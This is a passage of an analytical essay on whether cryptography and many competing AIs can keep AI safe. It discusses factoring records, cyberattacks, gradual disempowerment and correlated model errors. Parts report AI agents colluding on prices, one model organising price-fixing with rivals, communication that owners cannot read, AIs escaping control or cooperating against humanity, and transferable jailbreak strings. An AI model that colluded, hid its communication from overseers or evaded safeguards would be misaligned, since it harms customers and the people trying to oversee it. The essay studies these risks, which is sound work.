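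More AI results in cryptography may follow. On 30 November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had seen an unpublished Anthropic result, apparently found entirely by prompting Claude. He called it very significant but said it did not concern RSA, according to EconoTimes' *Kobeissi Says Anthropic Cryptography Result Does Not Concern RSA* (2026). Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said the result would not threaten today's encryption, according to Constantin's *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (2026).

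### What the 2026 factoring records show

In September 2026 AI helped people break the factoring record twice. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), which is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

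The best published method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve. Its cost for a number N grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Taking Weis's 30 GPU-years as the starting point gives these estimates:

| Length of N | Cost compared with 896 bits | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1024 bits | 30 | 900 |
| 2048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion |

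With 10,000 processors, an organisation could factor a 1024-bit number in about a month. A 2048-bit number, the usual size today, would take about a million years even with a million processors. The formula is only a rough guide over such a large jump, but *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same ratio between the work needed for the two sizes, and attributes the factoring records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical break. The estimates would no longer hold if an AI found a better method.

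Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic curves rather than RSA, and the best known attack on them with ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. A large quantum computer could break both schemes, but the computer scientist Justin Thaler thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will build one in the 2020s, according to MEXC.

### Getting round the mathematics

An attacker can often get around cryptography without breaking the mathematics. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, repeats his old warning that mathematics secures nothing until someone turns it into software and runs it on real machines. An AI could copy a key from a badly protected computer, exploit a mistake in the code that checks signatures, or trick the owner into signing. Pueyo made the point about owners against Srinivasan, writing that cryptography is only as strong as the people who hold the keys. In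 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with what its staff saw on screen, so that they approved the transfer with genuine keys.

Srinivasan argues that crypto wallets have taught hundreds of millions of people to keep their keys both safe and available, since they lose money if they fail at either. But a key that is always available gives thieves more chances to steal it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

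Many owners will also willingly give their keys to an AI. For example, a drone fleet that has to react faster than people can will need an AI to sign its commands. Cryptography then keeps out other people's AIs but doesn't limit the owner's. This fits Srinivasan's picture of many AIs, each confined to its own territory, better than his claim that cryptography constrains every AI.

AI can also help the defenders. Srinivasan suggested in 2023 that people could use AI to attack their own code until it had no faults left. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such a proof covers every input within its stated bounds, not just the ones somebody tests. People once spent 20 person-years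 verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Claude's proofs can be much narrower, such as one showing that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. These proofs reduce the danger from faulty code, but they can't stop an owner from being fooled into signing.

Srinivasan concedes that AI may overcome all these limits. He suggests that someone might combine AI's probabilistic thinking with the strict logic of ordinary computers, which he called an open research problem in 2025. AIs already do this for mathematics and some software by writing proofs and having a computer check every step. In those fields, the checking Srinivasan expected people to do has been reduced to making sure the AI proved the right statement.

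## Whether many competing AIs would be safer than one

If the limits on each AI fail, people have to rely on rival AIs for protection. Srinivasan welcomes this. When Labenz remarked in the Cognitive Revolution conversation that containing the spread of AI would be very difficult, Srinivasan called this "really good", reasoning that if everybody has an AI, nobody has an advantage.

### The case for many AIs

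This view has some historical support. Many of the worst political crimes of the last century happened where one ruler or party held unchecked power, and societies with several centres of power have found it easier to correct their mistakes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on research that the Foresight Institute wants to fund, lists further dangers of relying on one AI project. The project's leaders could impose values that much of the world rejects, and the chance to run it would attract ruthless people. Fewer outsiders would look for faults in its AI. A nuclear-armed rival might also attack first if the project seemed about to succeed.

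A world without a singleton also gives people more chances to get the design right. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to make GPT-4 behave acceptably, because they had never seen anything like it. Their successors learned by trial and error on weaker models. People can replace a flawed AI that is too weak to stop them, but the first serious mistake in designing a singleton might be permanent. A single company that improved one controllable AI after another would get the same benefit without rivals, though.

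Rivals matter more once an AI has escaped control. A law-abiding majority of AIs might contain a rogue one, just as societies contain criminals without making everybody honest. How much protection the majority gives depends on the balance between offence and defence. Suppose rogue AIs hold 1% of all AI resources and the rest cooperate against them. The defenders have 99 times the resources, so they can win even if stopping an attack takes 50 times as much as launching it, but they lose if it takes 200 times as much.

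Srinivasan's hope that open weights would let people find inputs that disable an AI depends on models keeping such blind spots, and he guessed that developers could probably reduce them. Labenz raised the possibility that each halving of the failure rate would take ten times as much defensive training. Cutting failures a thousandfold would then take about ten billion times as much, so the blind spots would last. But someone would still have to get the disabling input to the AI, and its owner could block that input after the first use. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

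Labenz didn't oppose open models in general. He thought most AI safety researchers would agree that Meta's release of Llama 2 had been good for safety, because it let outsiders study how a capable model works inside. He worried about later models that would be so powerful that nobody could predict what would happen if they spread.

### When everybody includes attackers

He compared spreading AI with sending every home a kit for gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger abilities to study it. Some of the eight billion recipients might find life-saving drugs, and others new pathogens. Srinivasan conceded that an option isn't good just because its opposite is bad, but then returned to his distrust of governments and gave no reason to think the kits would be safe.

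The comparison shows a gap in the argument that nobody has an advantage if everybody has an AI. Suppose one person in a million would use such a kit to start a pandemic. If 100 people have kits, the chance that any of them would is about 1 in 10,000. If everyone on Earth has one, about 8,000 people would. Owning a kit doesn't protect anyone from a virus made with someone else's, and deterrence doesn't help much when the attacker wants to die or expects to remain anonymous.

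Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary skills and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects people to discover some eventually, and thinks superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner. He admits this is partly intuition, and that people with different training often don't share it. But he points out that the atomic bomb would have seemed absurd to anyone who didn't know the physics, since it works by bringing together two pieces of metal that a person could carry.

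Srinivasan mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as the kind of threat that governments know how to handle. Nielsen draws the opposite lesson, noting that the cult was trying to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and that this would probably be much easier now. A perfectly obedient AI would be enough for such a cult, even if the AI had no wish to harm people. This is a serious problem for Srinivasan's thesis, which treats AI as amplified intelligence, because amplification works for every user.

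Whether a discovery is ruinous also depends on what people have already built. In Nielsen's example, long-range nuclear missiles would be less dangerous in a world that already had an effective missile shield. So a world of many AIs could be fairly safe if defences came first, although he thinks some discoveries may be impossible to defend against.

Cybersecurity is a good test of Srinivasan's claim because attackers and defenders already use similar AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September 2026 that the same AI is more useful to an attacker. An attack either works or doesn't, so an automated system can keep trying until it gets in, whereas defence has no such clear sign of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch can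 shut down the network it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive step and answer for it.

At that point nobody had seen attacks rise in line with the new capabilities, but the rise had come by November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining hacking software originally written for security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools were easy to detect. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

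This evidence counts against the idea that equal access produces equal strength, but it is weaker evidence against open weights, because attackers were also buying access to models illegally. Defenders do benefit too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and AI leaves them less time to do so. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC announced on 1 December that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw.

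Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some help. If defenders can use the best closed models several months before comparable open ones appear, they can look for weaknesses first. This is an argument for releasing strong models in stages, but it works only while closed models stay ahead, whereas Srinivasan wants parity.

### Competition among AIs

Even if nobody misuses an AI, competition could gradually favour the ones that care least about people. An AI that spends some of its resources on human welfare has less to spend on growth. Suppose that such AIs start with 99% of all AI resources but grow 10% more slowly, so that they complete 0.9 doublings while the others complete one. After the faster group has doubled n times, the slower group's share is

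99 / (99 + 2^(n/10))

The slower group's share is still 98% after 10 doublings, but it falls to 76% after 50, drops below half after about 66, and reaches 9% after 100. A bigger handicap makes the share fall faster. If concern for people halves the growth rate, the share falls to 76% after 10 doublings and 9% after 20.

Physical growth alone could not reach 100 doublings within the solar system. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, which could double about 13 times before it equalled all the sunlight reaching Earth, and about 44 times before it equalled the Sun's whole output. AI starts from a much smaller base, so it could double more times, but probably fewer than 60. With a 10% handicap, the AIs that care about people would still hold most of the resources when growth reached that limit. But the faster group can also take chips and customers from the slower one, even after total growth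 has stopped.

The majority could prevent the decline by taxing the fast growers, refusing to trade with them or shutting down those that broke agreed rules. This would be easiest early on, when the offenders held only 1%, but the problem would also seem least urgent then. The majority would need to identify which AIs were neglecting people, and each member would be tempted to leave enforcement to others.

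Caring about people may not be a handicap for an AI. It's often an advantage now, because companies want AI that won't embarrass them or cheat their customers, and developers compete to supply it. That pressure depends on people being the customers, so it would weaken if AIs came to do most of their business with one another.

### Displacement without attack

Labenz answered the demand for an actuator with the example of habitat loss. People caused most of the recent extinctions by using land for their own purposes until the animals had nowhere to live, rather than by hunting them down one by one. The gradual takeover of production that Labenz described could likewise leave little room for human needs.

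He supported this with small examples of people becoming unnecessary. Nvidia researchers had used GPT-4 to write the scoring rules that teach a robot hand to twirl a pencil, and GPT-4 wrote them better than human experts did. Srinivasan counted such disruption as part of the normal world and pointed out that about 40% of Americans worked in farming in 1900, before employment moved to manufacturing and then to paperwork and law.

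The farming comparison shows that an economy can survive the loss of its main occupation, but farm workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. If AI can do most work at least as well and more cheaply, displaced workers may have no comparable jobs to move to. Srinivasan's reply is also partly about what to call the outcome. Whatever it is called, people could lose nearly all their influence through ordinary business decisions.

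Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Employers have to attract workers, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI does this work, institutions have less need to serve people's interests. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Losses of influence could also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power would have less money and leverage to defend their political rights.

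Having many AIs doesn't prevent them from replacing human workers and could speed it up. A company that kept its human staff out of kindness would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that slowed automation might fall behind its neighbours. With many AIs, though, people could still own shares in AI companies and rely on courts to protect them. Under a single dominant AI, people would have only the property rights it allowed. Ownership is enough only if states continue to defend the claims of people whose work they no longer need, and Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that they would do so indefinitely.

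### AIs that cooperate with one another

A balance of power protects people only if the AIs don't combine against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. People couldn't take part, he said, because they couldn't reliably check what the AIs' code would do.

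AIs that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't, as a simple game shows. Two AIs each gain 3 if both keep a deal and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the breaker gains 5 and the other nothing. Each AI gains more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1. Now suppose that each can read the other's program, and that each program keeps the deal only with programs that will do the same. An AI that planned to cheat would be found out in advance and get 1, so keeping the deal becomes the better choice. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes research by Andrew Critch and colleagues on code-reading programs as hopeful, because AIs representing different people could reach agreements that are now too risky or expensive. The same technique would also help AIs reach agreements against people.

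This kind of cooperation is still speculative for today's AIs, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read reliably. But AIs can already cooperate in simpler ways. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had AI agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't send each other messages. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised price-fixing with its AI competitors while running a simulated vending-machine business.

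The experiments show that AIs can stop competing with each other without anyone intending it, at the expense of the customers that competition was supposed to protect. They don't show AIs joining forces against their owners, since these agents were following instructions to make money for the businesses they ran.

Owners may also find collusion hard to detect. Labenz described research in which a small connecting network let a language model work with an image model by passing information between them as lists of numbers that people can't easily interpret. Developers could require AIs to communicate in ordinary language so that people could read the logs, but he noted that this would lose information and efficiency. Competition gives developers a reason to drop the requirement.

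Even if the AIs stay loyal, their owners may fight. Srinivasan predicted a "war of the gods", and a balance of power doesn't guarantee peace. The European powers were fairly evenly matched in 1914 and still went to war. Nuclear deterrence has worked so far among a small number of governments that could usually expect to identify an attacker. AI could involve many more parties, and a cyberattack can be hard to trace. An owner who expected a rival's AI to pull ahead would also have a reason to strike before it did.

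### How different the AIs are

Rival AIs provide the most protection when they fail in different ways. Suppose five AIs check every plan, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, all five will miss only one dangerous plan in 100,000. But if they all miss the same plans, they will miss one in ten, the same as a single AI.

Today's models are alike in many respects. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Someone who consulted several AIs for independent opinions might therefore get much the same opinion from each.

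AI models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among three wrong answers, they would have matched only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built the models, so the problem may not disappear as AI improves.

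Srinivasan can fairly reply that models differ in ways that matter to their owners. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) compared how models described thousands of political figures. It found that Chinese and Western models judged some of these people differently, and that the same model could give different judgements in Chinese and English. This fits his prediction that each group will have an AI with its own outlook. But the same trick can still work on models that differ in their political judgements.

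Andy Zou and colleagues showed this kind of shared weakness in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used open models to find strings of text that made the models ignore their safety training, then tried the strings on closed models. The attacks often worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Claude 2. This partly supports Srinivasan's idea that open weights help people find ways to stop an AI, since a weakness found in an open model may also exist in a closed one. It also means an attacker could use one discovery against several of the AIs that are supposed to keep one another in check.

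Open weights increase the number of owners much faster than the number of different AIs. If a million organisations run copies of the same Kimi model, an input that disables one copy is likely to work on most of the others. Organisations can retrain their copies but may unknowingly keep flaws from the original. Distillation can also spread flaws between companies, because a model trained on a rival's answers can learn the rival's mistakes along with its skills.
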